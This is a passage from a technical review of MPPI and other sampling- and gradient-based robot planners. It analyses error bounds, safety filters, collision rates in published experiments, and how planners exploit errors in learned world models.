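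A large penalty has the same effect because it raises C. Suppose the task costs range from 0 to 10 and the temperature is 5. A penalty of up to 10 doubles C, which again requires 163,000 times as many samples for the same bound. With a penalty of 1,000, the exponential factor has nearly 9,000 digits, and the bound is useless.

This is a worst case, and the actual error may grow more slowly. Lei and colleagues also give a sharper bound, which depends on how unevenly the weights are distributed. If a fraction p of the samples is safe, all the safe samples have the same cost, and the penalty excludes the rest, the exponential factor becomes 1/√p, which grows as safe samples become rarer but doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. For the 30-step plan this factor is about 210, so the planner needs about 44,000 times as many samples as it would if every sample were safe.

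The results guarantee only that plans obey limits on the actions. Lei and colleagues assume that the allowed actions form a convex set, so an average of allowed actions is always allowed. But an average of plans that avoid an obstacle may hit it. In their simulation of a four-link arm moving through a narrow passage, collisions with obstacles, self-collisions and joint limit violations are only penalized, so even a plan close to the theoretical ideal can include them.

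In the simulation, lowering the temperature brought the ideal MPPI plan closer to the best plan found offline, but generally increased the error from using only 5,000 samples. At a fixed temperature, that sampling error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. Both the sampling error and the ideal plan's distance from the best plan were generally smaller when Lei and colleagues centred the samples on the best plan instead of on zero. This supports warm starts as long as the old plan is still good.

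Lei and colleagues also prove that the controlled system reaches a neighbourhood of its target within a finite time with high probability. They do not claim permanent stability, because MPPI draws new random samples each time it replans, so a bad update is always possible. If each update has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad and the robot replans ten times a second, the chance of at least one bad update in a minute is 45%. A bad update need not cause a collision, since the robot may recover at the next replan.

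Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions*, divide the error into the same two parts, one from the temperature and one from the limited number of samples. Their stability result assumes that a suitable stabilising controller exists for MPPI to approximate, and it covers only a finite period because the random disturbances are unbounded.

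### Shrinking the noise as well

A planner can also approach the best plan by reducing the noise and the temperature together. In *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025) multiply the standard deviation of the noise by a factor β and the temperature by β². For small β, the error in the plan shrinks with β² and the extra cost with β⁴.

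Their algorithm reduces β at each iteration. In one example it multiplies β by about 0.71 each time, and after ten iterations the temperature is 1/512 of its initial value. It also uses a correction term, common in MPPI, that makes the expected result independent of where the planner centres its samples. In the tanh example, repeating the update committed the planner to one side of an obstacle. With the correction term and unlimited samples, repetition alone does not do this, and the plan moves to the better side only as β shrinks.

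These rates apply to smooth problems without constraints and with a single best plan. They also leave out the error from limited samples.

The wall problem, with cost (x − 2)² and a wall at x = 1, shows the effect of a constraint. Suppose MPPI samples evenly around the wall and rejects every sample beyond it. At low temperatures, averaging leaves a small margin of about λ/2 before the wall. But because the cost has a slope at the wall, the extra cost shrinks only in proportion to λ, and so as β² instead of β⁴.

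With an l1 penalty of weight w instead of rejection, samples beyond the wall keep some of their weight, and the average lies about

```
λ · (1/(w − 2) − 1/2)
```

past the wall for any w above 2. A weight of 3 is exact, but at a temperature of 0.01 MPPI stops about 5 mm beyond the wall. The average stays on the safe side only if the weight is at least 4, twice the Lagrange multiplier. A penalty that is exact for an optimiser can therefore be too small for a planner that averages.

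Very low temperatures also make MPPI rely on small cost differences that may come from errors in the model. Yoon and Kim show in their work on residual-conservative MPPI that the resulting distortion of the weights is at most proportional to the prediction error divided by the temperature. Their planner therefore raises the temperature when its predictions turn out to be wrong. It then also increases the margin and the penalty and reduces the noise.

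At a higher temperature, however, one side of an obstacle also needs a larger cost advantage before the average is safe. Yoon and Kim's analysis assumes that the nominal plan is already in the safe region with high probability, so it does not cover a robot whose plan lies between two routes.

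## Measured violation rates when the model is known

When the planner's model is also the simulator, every collision comes from the planning rather than from model mismatch. Measured collision rates for plain MPPI still range from zero to 80% of runs. The rates vary with the scene, the number of samples and how researchers count violations.

### Rates per step, per run and per plan

Suppose a robot has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation at each step. If p is that chance, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is

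```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

This gives 9.5% over 1,000 steps, which take 100 seconds at ten steps a second. Over an hour it gives 97%.

Violations tend to cluster, because a robot that enters an obstacle usually stays there for several steps. If each collision lasts 20 steps and 1 step in 10,000 is in violation, there is one collision every 200,000 steps. The chance of a collision in a 1,000-step run is then about 0.5%, compared with 9.5% if violations at each step were independent. Readers therefore can't reliably estimate the rate per run from the rate per step unless the researchers also report how long violations last.

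Violation rates per plan can differ from collision rates per run. Park and colleagues tested a version of their planner that averages all its samples without grouping them first. The averaged plan met the constraints only 80% of the time, yet the robot did not collide in any of ten runs. The robot carried out only the first action of each plan, so later plans could correct the rest.

A planner with no observed collisions may still have a nonzero collision rate. After 20 independent runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 14%. After 100 such runs, it is 3%.

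### Plain MPPI in hard and easy tests

Park and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot driving past two fixed obstacles and one moving one, with 20 runs at each sample count. Plain MPPI collided in 80% of runs with 20 samples, 50% with 50 and 30% with 300. Their own planner, which adjusts the samples and groups them before averaging, did not collide in any run.

Both planners drew the same number of samples in the comparison, which favours the new one. Plain MPPI took about 1.7 milliseconds per replan whether it drew 20 samples or 300, and the new planner took about 9 milliseconds. Given 9 milliseconds, plain MPPI could probably have drawn many more samples and collided less often.

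Plain MPPI did even worse in a second test. *MPPI-DBaS* (Wang, Cheng and Tao, 2025) simulated a car following a path at 5 m/s through narrow gaps between obstacles. In 20 runs, plain MPPI succeeded once, collided 8 times and stopped 11 times. The paper's variant succeeded in all 20.

The variant makes two changes. Plain MPPI received a penalty only when a predicted path hit an obstacle, so a near miss cost no more than a wide berth. The variant adds a barrier cost that grows without limit as the car approaches an obstacle. It also multiplies the variance of the sampling noise by

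```
0.4 · ln(e + barrier cost of the current plan)
```

This factor is 0.4 in open space and about 1.6 when the barrier cost is 50, so the planner searches more widely near obstacles. This may explain why it no longer got stuck, but the test doesn't show how much each change contributed. Wang, Cheng and Tao say that their method ensures hard safety, but violations remain possible because the barrier acts only through the cost and the planner still averages its samples.

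The test also checks for collisions at only eight points on the car's outline, up to 2 metres apart. A round obstacle with a 2-metre radius could overlap the side of the car by 27 cm between two of these points without counting as a collision.

Plain MPPI can also do very well. In *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (Inoue, Huang and Kalise, 2026), it steered a simulated point mass through a field of fourteen round obstacles and reached the goal without a collision in all 100 runs, at both a low and a high temperature. In another test, it passed through a 70 cm gap between two obstacles in all 100 runs at each temperature.

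This planner drew 131,072 samples at each replan, over 400 times the largest number in Park and colleagues' test. It planned 5 seconds ahead instead of 0.9, and it rejected colliding samples instead of penalising them. It also correlated the noise from step to step, which makes long, steady swerves more likely. All the obstacles stood still. Any of these differences could account for part of the better result.

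Because it used so many samples, plain MPPI took about 120 milliseconds for its slower replans on a laptop, longer than the 100-millisecond control period. The simulation could pause until the planner finished, but a real robot would have needed fewer samples or faster hardware.

Inoue and colleagues' own planner keeps 256 sampling centres and moves them towards the ones whose neighbourhoods contain many safe, low-cost plans. At the high temperature it stayed further from the obstacles than plain MPPI, with a median closest approach of 46 cm against 10 cm. But it succeeded in only 90 of 100 runs. A run fails if the robot collides or does not reach its goal, so up to ten runs may have included a collision.

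A robot arm experiment in the same study shows why these two kinds of failure need to be counted separately. At the high temperature, plain MPPI never brought the arm to its target in 100 runs, usually because it was too cautious. Its median closest approach to an obstacle was a third of a link's length, more than for any other planner in the test.

The point mass typically reached its goal in 5.8 seconds at the low temperature, so the 100 successful runs amount to only about ten minutes of driving. With no collisions in that time, the true rate in the same scene could still be as high as about 18 an hour.

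### Filters that limit the approach to an obstacle

Several MPPI variants add a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Many filters use a barrier function h, which is zero at the edge of an obstacle and positive outside it. The filter requires

```
h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − α) · h(x_k),    with 0 < α ≤ 1
```

If h is the distance to a wall and α = 0.2, a robot 2 metres away may come at most 40 cm closer in one step. If MPPI's action would bring it 60 cm closer, the filter substitutes the nearest action that meets the condition, which brings it 40 cm closer.

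A filter can change only the final action, or every action in every sample. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) explains why it helps to filter the samples too. If the filter changes only the final action, the robot's motion may differ from what the planner predicted. The filter may then have to intervene repeatedly, which can make the robot oscillate.

Barrier filters can fail when the actuators are too weak. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 5 m/s, chooses an action ten times a second and can slow by at most 0.5 m/s each time. With full braking, it travels another 2.25 metres before it stops. A filter with α = 0.5 intervenes only when the robot is less than 1 metre from the wall. By then, no available action meets the barrier condition and a crash is unavoidable.

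With α = 0.1, the filter intervenes at 5 metres and reduces the speed by about 10% per step, which the brakes can deliver. The robot never hits the wall, but it starts braking more than twice as early as necessary.

Two conditions can also conflict. Suppose a robot has 30 cm of space on each side, and a person approaches from each side at 10 cm per step. With α = 0.2, each gap may shrink by at most 6 cm. The robot must therefore move at least 4 cm right to satisfy the condition on the left gap, and at least 4 cm left to satisfy the one on the right. It can't do both, so it needs a fallback.

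*BR-MPPI* (Parwana, Kim et al., 2025) compared five safety-oriented MPPI variants on five simulated robots, with 100 trials for each combination. Each of the four existing variants was unsafe in at least one trial on at least one robot. The paper attributes the violations to actuator limits that left some filters without a solution or altered the safe action, and to safety feedback that is valid only near the nominal plan.

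The new planner had no unsafe trials on any of the robots, although its safety condition has no proof. It plans α along with the robot's actions, so each sample contains both the actions and the changes in α for every obstacle. The planner adjusts these values until they are consistent. Near an obstacle, an extra penalty favours negative values of α, which make the robot move away.

The new planner reached the goal in 87% to 100% of trials, depending on the robot. The other trials ended when the robot got stuck or ran out of time. Its average computation time ranged from 26 to 145 milliseconds per command, so the slowest case would allow only about seven commands a second.

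### Several obstacles at once

With several obstacles, the filter must respect all their barrier functions. An earlier method combines them into one smooth function, the soft minimum:

```
soft minimum = −(1/ρ) · ln(e^(−ρ·h_1) + e^(−ρ·h_2) + …)
```

The soft minimum is never above the true minimum, so the filter is conservative. The difference is largest where several barriers have the same value, as in the middle of a gap. With two equal barriers, the soft minimum is too low by (ln 2)/ρ.

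In one of Coker and Cui's gaps, both barriers have a value of 0.606 at the centre. At ρ = 1, the soft minimum there is −0.087, so the filter removes every path through the gap even though it is open, and drawing more samples cannot help. At ρ = 2, the soft minimum is 0.26, and the vehicle is allowed to pass.

The simulations match this calculation. In 1,050 runs where the theory predicted a closed gap, the vehicle never went through, and it came to a permanent stop in 99.6% of them. None of these runs violated a safety constraint.

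Raising ρ reopens the gap, but very large values cause numerical errors near ties. Coker and Cui ran 400 tests at each value of ρ on a map with nine constraints. They recorded no violations for ρ between 5 and 50, but found 34 at ρ = 200 and 53 at ρ = 1,000.

The paper's own filter uses the true minimum of the barrier values and enforces the condition for every barrier close to that minimum. It had no violations on the nine-constraint map or in 550 runs through gaps. A version that enforced the condition only for the smallest barrier violated constraints. In a narrow gap, such a filter can push a vehicle away from one obstacle and towards the other.

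Coker and Cui prove that the vehicle stays safe if the filter always has a solution and runs continuously. A computer runs it in time steps, and the vehicle can leave the safe set if the steps are too long. In their tests, running the filter every 2 milliseconds prevented this.

### Filters that use a precomputed safe set

Reachability analysis accounts for actuator limits from the start. For every state, it calculates how close the robot will come to an obstacle with the best possible actions and the worst possible disturbances. In the braking example, it marks a robot moving towards the wall at 5 m/s as unsafe when it is less than 2.25 metres away, because no action can prevent a crash.

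In *DualGuard MPPI*, Borquez, Raus and colleagues compute this set in advance and use it to filter actions twice. At each step of each sample, the filter keeps the sampled action while the state is inside the safe set and switches to the safest action at the set's boundary. MPPI then averages the filtered samples. Since an average of safe actions can be unsafe, the filter also checks the final action before the robot executes it.

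Borquez and colleagues tested six planners on a miniature car that drove laps of a track at up to 1.4 m/s. Each planner drew 1,000 samples 50 times a second. Plain MPPI with a penalty for obstacles failed at a tight corner, and so did a version that penalised entering the precomputed unsafe set. With a filter on the final action, both planners completed their laps.

Filtering the samples as well as the final action reduced the car's lap time to 15.1 seconds, from 16.4 and 16.5 seconds for the planners that filtered only the final action. It increased computation time from about 1.8 to 2.5 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds available.

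The guarantee depends on the assumed disturbances. Borquez and colleagues allowed for velocity errors of up to 0.1 m/s in each direction. At full speed, a heading error of about 4° produces a sideways velocity error of that size.

Computing the safe set also takes a lot of computation. The car has three state variables, so a grid with 100 values for each has a million points. A robot with six state variables would need a trillion. The set also has to be recomputed when the obstacles change, so the method suits a fixed track better than a busy street.

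### The results side by side

The table gives the main results for plain MPPI and the proposed planners. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Study | Scene | Runs per planner | Samples per replan | Plain MPPI | Proposed planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Wheeled robot, three obstacles | 20 | 20 | 80% collided | None collided |
| Same | Same | 20 | 50 | 50% collided | None collided |
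| Same | Same | 20 | 300 | 30% collided | None collided |
| Wang, Cheng and Tao | Car, narrow gaps | 20 | – | 40% collided, 55% stopped | None collided or stopped |
| Inoue and colleagues, low temperature | Point mass, 14 obstacles | 100 | 131,072 | None failed | None failed |
| Same, high temperature | Same | 100 | 131,072 | None failed | 10% collided or did not arrive |
| Borquez and colleagues | Real miniature car on a track | 1 | 1,000 | Failed at a corner | Completed its laps |
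| Parwana and colleagues | Five simulated robots | 100 per robot | – | Not in this test | No unsafe trials |
| Coker and Cui | Vehicle, gap between two obstacles | 550 | – | Not in this test | No violations |

The evidence is weaker than the last column makes it look. The bounds on the true collision rate range from 14% for the planners with 20 runs to about 0.5% for Coker and Cui's 550 runs. The single run on the miniature car gives almost no information about the collision rate.

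### Gradient-based planners and real robots

*Constrained Sampling MPC for Safe Contact-Rich Control* (Wang, Romeres and colleagues, 2026) compares a gradient-based planner with a sampling planner. The sampling planner resembles MPPI but reduces its noise in stages, and it raises the penalty on violations whenever its samples break a constraint. The task was to move a simulated mobile robot's hand past a cylindrical obstacle to a target pose. There were five targets, with five trials for each.

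The gradient-based planner took 6.4 seconds on average to get close to the target and ended with a position error of 7.5 cm. The sampling planner took 4.1 seconds but ended 18.7 cm away. A hybrid that starts with sampling and finishes with gradients took 3.4 seconds and had an error of 5.5 cm. Wang, Romeres and colleagues don't report collision rates for the three planners, so the comparison doesn't show which is safer. They also note that the hybrid isn't guaranteed to produce a feasible plan when it switches near a constraint boundary.

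In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot trotted past an obstacle. When the planner rejected samples that violated constraints, it had almost none left to use near the obstacle, whereas with the adaptive penalty it could use all of them. The robot avoided the obstacle with both methods, so a shortage of safe samples doesn't always lead to a collision.

The tests on real robots are small. Park and colleagues' planner completed ten runs past seven fixed obstacles without a collision, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. In simulation, the planner had adjusted its samples with gradient steps, but on the real robot they clipped the commands instead to save computing time. The real-robot runs therefore did not test the full method, and they did not include plain MPPI.

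Parwana and colleagues flew a small quadrotor through a narrow corridor that it failed to enter under plain MPPI. The quadrotor and the miniature car both operated in prepared test areas, so neither experiment provides a failure rate for vehicles in everyday use.

### Baseline tuning and the choice of scenes

Researchers who propose a planner usually also tune the baseline they compare it with. *BC-MPPI* (Ezeji, Ziegltrum et al., 2025) tested a simulated quadrotor among 3 to 15 obstacles. The baseline, which only penalised violations, never reached its target, even in the simplest scenes. Poor tuning is a plausible explanation, since other simulated drones using a fixed penalty have avoided every obstacle.

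Ezeji and colleagues' own planner uses a neural network to predict how badly each sample will violate the constraints, and gives less weight to samples that look unsafe. The planner had fewer collisions than a stronger baseline in the most complex scenes. But the network explained only 8% of the variation in violations on test data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the network's predictions.

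Other researchers acknowledge that tuning affects their results. Borquez and colleagues say that better settings might have let the unfiltered planners complete their laps. Coker and Cui raised the temperature from 1 to 300 for every planner on their nine-constraint map, because at 1 the first plan depended almost entirely on a single sample. Parwana and colleagues tuned all five of their planners with an automatic search, which is fairer, but they selected settings mainly for task success. A user who cared most about safety might have chosen different settings.

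The scenes are also harder than most that a robot encounters, because an easy scene would not reveal differences between the planners. Several studies repeat one scene many times with different random numbers. Park and colleagues' 20 runs all use the same obstacles, as do Inoue and colleagues' 100 runs through the obstacle field. These runs measure how much random sampling affects the results in one scene, but they provide little evidence about other arrangements of obstacles.

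None of these studies draws its scenes from a record of ordinary use, so their rates cannot be used to predict how often a robot will crash. If a planner collides in 30% of difficult scenes, a robot that meets one every day will crash about twice a week, while a robot that meets one a year will crash about once every three years.

The rates also depend on accurate knowledge of the robot's shape. Parwana and colleagues repeated part of their test with a neural network that estimated the distance between the robot and the obstacles. This made the planner more than twice as fast, and two of the three robots still had no collisions. The third, a simple wheeled robot, went from colliding in none of 100 trials with exact distances to colliding in 11 with the estimated distances.

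## Constraint violations when the planner searches a learned model

A learned world model is a neural network trained on recorded examples to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Engineers use one when they can't write down the physics, for instance when a robot handles rope or sees only camera images. The predictions contain errors, and a planner that compares many plans tends to choose one that these errors make look better than it is.

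A learned model's errors are present during the search and affect which plan the planner selects. In the parking tests, by contrast, Shi introduced each mismatch after the planner had finished, so the planner could not favour manoeuvres that depended on it.

### How search selects favourable errors

Suppose a planner compares 20 plans that all cut a corner too closely, each taking the robot 10 cm into an obstacle. The model predicts each plan's clearance with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 cm. A plan looks safe if its error is above +10 cm, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 looks safe is

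```
1 − (1 − 0.16)^20 ≈ 0.97
```

If the planner rejects every plan that looks unsafe and picks the quickest of the rest, it will carry out an unsafe plan 97% of the time. This happens even when a slower, safe plan is available, because the planner picks the unsafe shortcut that looks safe.

The model in this example is right on average, but the plans that pass the check have an average error of 15 cm because only plans with large favourable errors can pass. Pham and Bera (2026) likewise point out in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that a low average error in prediction tests does not establish that a model is accurate on the plans an optimiser selects.

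The effect grows with the number of plans. The last column gives the extra clearance the planner must require to reduce the chance of accepting an unsafe plan to 5%.

| Unsafe plans compared | Chance that at least one looks safe | Average predicted clearance of the best-looking plan | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −10 cm | 6 cm |
| 20 | 97% | +9 cm | 18 cm |
| 1,000 | about 100% | +22 cm | 29 cm |

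A margin large enough for checking one plan is therefore too small for choosing among a thousand. But the required margin grows slowly with the number of plans, so a designer who knows the size of the errors can still allow for them.

This effect is usually called *model exploitation*. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the planner as an adversarial consumer of its own model, and *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the selected plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an image classifier answer wrongly. Failure after a good predicted score does not prove exploitation, however. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) lists two possible causes besides inaccurate predictions: the planner may have tried actions that the data do not cover, or the objective may not lead to success even when the optimiser minimises it well.

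### Shared errors, ensembles and familiar actions

Real prediction errors are correlated. Two plans that differ by a few centimetres get almost the same prediction, so a thousand similar samples may count as only a handful of independent ones. The chance that any of the 20 plans looks safe would fall back to 16% if they all had exactly the same error, and would be about 65% if they shared half of the error's variance. But shared errors also tend to persist. A robot that misjudges every route past an obstacle in the same way will probably misjudge them again when it next replans.

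An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task separately, usually from different parts of the data. Where they disagree, at least some of them are wrong. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses an ensemble in an early planner for learned models. The planner runs each action sequence through every network, averages the predicted rewards, and uses the worst predicted cost at each step to decide whether the plan is feasible. Otherwise it ranks plans much as constrained CEM does.

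If five networks make independent errors, an unsafe plan in the example passes all five about once in 10,000 times. The worst-case rule therefore reduces the chance that any of the 20 passes from 97% to 0.2%, while averaging the five predictions would reduce it only to 23%.

But networks trained on the same recordings lack the same information. If half of each network's error variance is shared by all five, the chance under the worst-case rule rises from 0.2% to 26%. An ensemble gives little protection against a hazard that is missing from the recordings, because every network may predict that it is safe.

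Liu and colleagues also had to learn what counts as a violation, since their robot receives only a signal that it has broken a constraint. Violations were rare in the data, which makes a classifier's accuracy misleading. If 1% of the recorded states are unsafe, a classifier that labels every state safe is 99% accurate but detects no unsafe states. They therefore stored safe and unsafe examples separately and limited the ratio between them during training. They report far fewer violations than earlier methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

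A planner can also stay close to the training data, where the errors are smaller. If the standard deviation in the example falls from 10 cm to 5 cm, the chance of accepting an unsafe plan falls to 37%, and at 3 cm it falls below 1%. But a single plan unlike anything in the data can raise the chance again. If its error has a standard deviation of 30 cm and the other 19 plans stay at 3 cm, it looks safe 37% of the time, while the chance that any of the others looks safe is still under 1%.

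One remedy is to require more clearance where the model's predictions are less certain. If the planner requires a predicted clearance of at least two standard deviations, the unfamiliar plan passes only 1% of the time. But the same rule would also reject an unfamiliar plan with 50 cm of true clearance 63% of the time. The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the size of the model's errors, which is hardest to get where data are missing.

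*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dilemma for self-driving cars. A planner that keeps to familiar actions can rely on the learned model's predictions but can hardly improve on the driving in the data. Collecting data on other actions means crashing, and recordings of competent drivers contain few crashes. *SAFER* therefore causes crashes in simulation, using partly trained drivers and scripted disturbances, while an expert labels each state with the action the driver should have taken. An MPPI planner then scores plans by predicted return minus a penalty for collision risk. The car completed 95% of its routes on average in the CARLA simulator, and further training on the planner's own driving made every type of collision rarer. But the collision penalty has an upper limit, so a large enough predicted return can still outweigh it.

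*Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that uses CEM to correct a robot when its usual policy gets stuck. The planner restricts its search by centring its samples on the action that the policy recommends. This made model exploitation less common than with unrestricted sampling, but did not eliminate it.

### Gradient search against sampling

Gradient-based planners adjust actions through a learned model in the same way that training adjusts the network's weights. The planner rolls out a plan, measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and computes how each action should change to reduce that distance. Most tests of this method have no safety constraints and count how often the robot reaches its goal. These tests are still relevant to safety, because the same kind of error can make a failing plan look successful or a colliding plan look safe.

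Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the gap between the true distance to the goal and the model's predicted distance, subtracting the second from the first. In a simulated maze, the gap grew during gradient search because the predicted distance fell steadily while the true distance did not fall. The cross-entropy method (CEM) had almost no gap.

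They propose two explanations. Gradient steps may move smoothly into action sequences unlike any in the training data, where the model's predictions are poor. Or the cost may be a jagged function of the actions, with many poor local minima, because training a model to predict accurately does nothing to make its derivatives smooth.

To test the first explanation, they ran the planner's action sequences in the simulator and added the true outcomes to the training data. To test the second, they trained the model on small disturbances chosen to increase its prediction error, which also smooths the objective that the planner minimizes. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot reached its goal. In Push-T the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, and Reacher is a simulated arm.

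| Task | Gradient search, original model | Gradient search, planner's data added | Gradient search, trained on disturbances | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Agrawal and colleagues tried the extra data on three tasks. It helped in only one and did not close the gap between model and simulator. They conclude that more data alone will not make gradient search reliable, but that may be too strong, since they tested only one way of adding data. The second method worked on every task and let gradient search match or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. It also narrowed the gap, so the shape of the cost function evidently affects which errors a planner finds.

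Long plans cause a separate problem because an early action affects the final state through every later prediction. The derivative of the final state with respect to that action is therefore a product with one factor per step. Over fifty steps, factors of 1.1 multiply the first action's effect by 117, while factors of 0.9 shrink it to 0.5%. Some actions then dominate the gradient, and the planner gets almost no information from it about the others.

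Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, avoid this by optimizing the intermediate states along with the actions. Their planner, GRASP, can start with states that the actions would not produce, then adjusts both until the states match the model's predictions. Each derivative passes through a single prediction, and random noise in the states helps the search leave poor local minima.

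But this gives the optimiser another way to find errors in the model. With image-based models, Psenka and colleagues could change a state far from the goal very slightly and make the model predict arrival at the goal in one step with no action. GRASP therefore ignores derivatives with respect to the model's input states. Using them reduced success on 40-step Push-T plans from 59.0% to 46.6%.

They ran 500 trials at each plan length, with the following results on Push-T:

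| Steps in the plan | CEM | Ordinary gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.0% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

CEM does better on short plans and worse on long ones, where it has more action values to sample. These rates count success inside the learned model, so they show which planner searches best, but a plan that succeeds there could still fail in the real world.

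Sampling-based planners can also exploit a learned model. In one Push-T example, Pham and Bera tracked a plan as CEM refined it. The predicted cost fell to 4.40, below the 4.75 predicted for an expert's successful plan, while the largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. CEM had lowered the predicted cost by moving away from the kind of actions in the model's training data.

The paper's own planner, LEAP, uses gradients but starts from a plan that another network generates based on the training data. It also clips the finished plan to the allowed range of actions and checks the goal by comparing both encoded images and predicted positions. Over four tasks with 100 trials each, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials and CEM in 77.5%, using the same world model.

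The starting plan probably explains much of the difference. In a smaller test with 50 trials per task, LEAP still succeeded 91.0% of the time without the second goal check, compared with 77.0% for CEM. Pham and Bera did not give CEM the same starting plan, so we can't tell from their comparison whether gradients or the better start mattered more.

LEAP's success rate rose from 94.0% to 96.5% when the solver's iteration limit was raised from five to ten, but fell to 91.0% at twenty. Model exploitation would produce this pattern, although each figure comes from only 200 trials.

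### Searching a neural network systematically

Branch-and-bound tries to escape local minima by ruling out whole regions of plans. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *BaB-ND*, apply it to learned models. Their planner repeats three steps:

1. Split the range of one action in two.
2. Estimate the lowest cost that any plan in each part could have.
3. Search the promising parts with CEM, and discard any part whose estimated lowest cost is higher than the best plan found so far.

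The first test of the new planner used an artificial cost function with 16 local minima in each dimension, two of which are the best. In one dimension, a gradient search from a random start reaches one of the best two about one time in eight. In ten dimensions, it reaches one of the best two in every dimension about once in a billion starts. In a 100-dimensional test, the new planner found the best value in 98 to 100 of the dimensions, while gradient descent, MPPI and CEM all reached worse solutions.

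An exact alternative is to translate the network into a mixed-integer program. Of 36 simplified pushing problems without obstacles, this method solved 6 optimally, found a worse solution to 3, and found no solution to the other 27 within five minutes. Branch-and-bound could handle 20-step plans with a network of more than 500,000 parameters.

Software that verifies neural networks computes bounds that provably hold, but these become too loose to be useful over a long plan. Shen and colleagues' planner gets its speed by estimating part of each bound from samples. These estimates can be wrong, so the planner can discard a region that contains the best plan, and it can't prove that no feasible plan exists.

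Even a proven optimum is optimal only in the model, and a more thorough search is also more likely to find plans that score well only because the model is wrong. In the experiments with real robots, plans with a lower predicted cost did lead to better results, so the model's errors were small enough for better search to help. The cost function included the obstacles in these tasks, and the published measures are final cost and task success, not collisions.

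### A comparison that counts violations

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) directly compares the safety of gradient-based and sampling planners. In two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a simulated point robot drives to a series of goals among circular hazards. PointGoal1 has 8 hazards in an area 3 metres square. PointGoal2 has 10 hazards and 10 vases in an area 4 metres square, and touching a vase also counts as a violation. Each episode ends at the first violation or after 1,000 steps.

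The world model learns only from recorded driving. It encodes the robot's sensor readings as 32 numbers and predicts how they change. Another network, the learned barrier, predicts the distance to the nearest violation. The planner subtracts a margin from that distance and lets the remainder shrink by at most 5% per step over a 10-step plan.

The gradient-based planner uses successive convex programming (SCP), which is closely related to SQP and linearises both the model and the barrier. Linearisation works badly on networks whose slopes change abruptly, so Younger builds the networks from smooth functions and, in most of the models, limits how much each layer can amplify changes in its input.

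SCP needs a starting plan, and one version uses its previous plan, shifted forward by a step. The other first runs a small MPPI search, with six rounds of 512 samples, and starts from either the shifted plan or the MPPI plan, whichever is better. Younger compares both versions with MPPI and CEM planners that get about as much computing time as the second version, 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step. In that time, the MPPI and CEM planners can draw 65,536 samples per round, 128 times as many as the small MPPI search. They rank unsafe samples below safe ones, as constrained CEM does.

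The main comparison pairs 240 episodes with the same layouts, covering both tasks and margins from 10 to 50 cm.

| Planner | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| SCP with a sampled start | 21% |
| MPPI, 128 times the samples | 25% |
| CEM, 128 times the samples | 25% |
| SCP from its previous plan | 58% |

SCP with a sampled start had a violation rate 3.8 percentage points lower than MPPI's, with a 95% interval from 9.0 points lower to 1.5 points higher. The result against CEM is similar, and neither difference is statistically significant. These episodes use only two of the six world models that Younger trained for 10-step plans. Over all six, with 720 pairs of episodes, the advantage disappears. The violation rate of SCP with a sampled start was 0.1 points lower than MPPI's and 0.7 points higher than CEM's.

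The difference between the two versions of SCP is far larger and appears on every model, probably because a solver that starts from its previous plan tends to stay near a bad local solution. In these tasks, the starting plan affected safety much more than the choice between gradients and samples did.

Drawing more samples did not make MPPI and CEM safer either. On PointGoal1, the 128-fold increase raised MPPI's violation rate from 23% to 24% and CEM's from 18% to 26%. Selecting favourable errors would raise the rates, but CEM's rise was only about ten episodes in 120.

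### Certified plans that still led to violations

SCP can provide more information about its plan than a sampler can. When SCP converges and the plan's rollout satisfies the barrier condition at every step, Younger calls the plan certified. A certified plan is approximately a KKT point of the planning problem in the model.

On PointGoal1 with no margin, SCP with a sampled start certified its plan at 97% of steps, but 57% of its 30 episodes ended in a violation (95% interval: 39% to 73%). A certified plan is safe only according to the learned barrier, and without a margin, a small error in that barrier is enough for the robot to touch a hazard. Over 1,000 steps, a risk of about 1 in 1,200 per step produces a violation rate of 57%.

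On PointGoal1, adding a 50 cm margin reduced violations from 57% of episodes to 7%. On PointGoal2, violations fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with margins of 10 and 20 cm, but rose to 43% at 50 cm. The 50 cm margin left hardly any free space, since the hazards and vases with their margins have a combined area of about 35 square metres, counting overlaps twice, in a region of 16 square metres. On 26% of steps the solver converged with the barrier still violated, which suggests that no feasible plan existed nearby.

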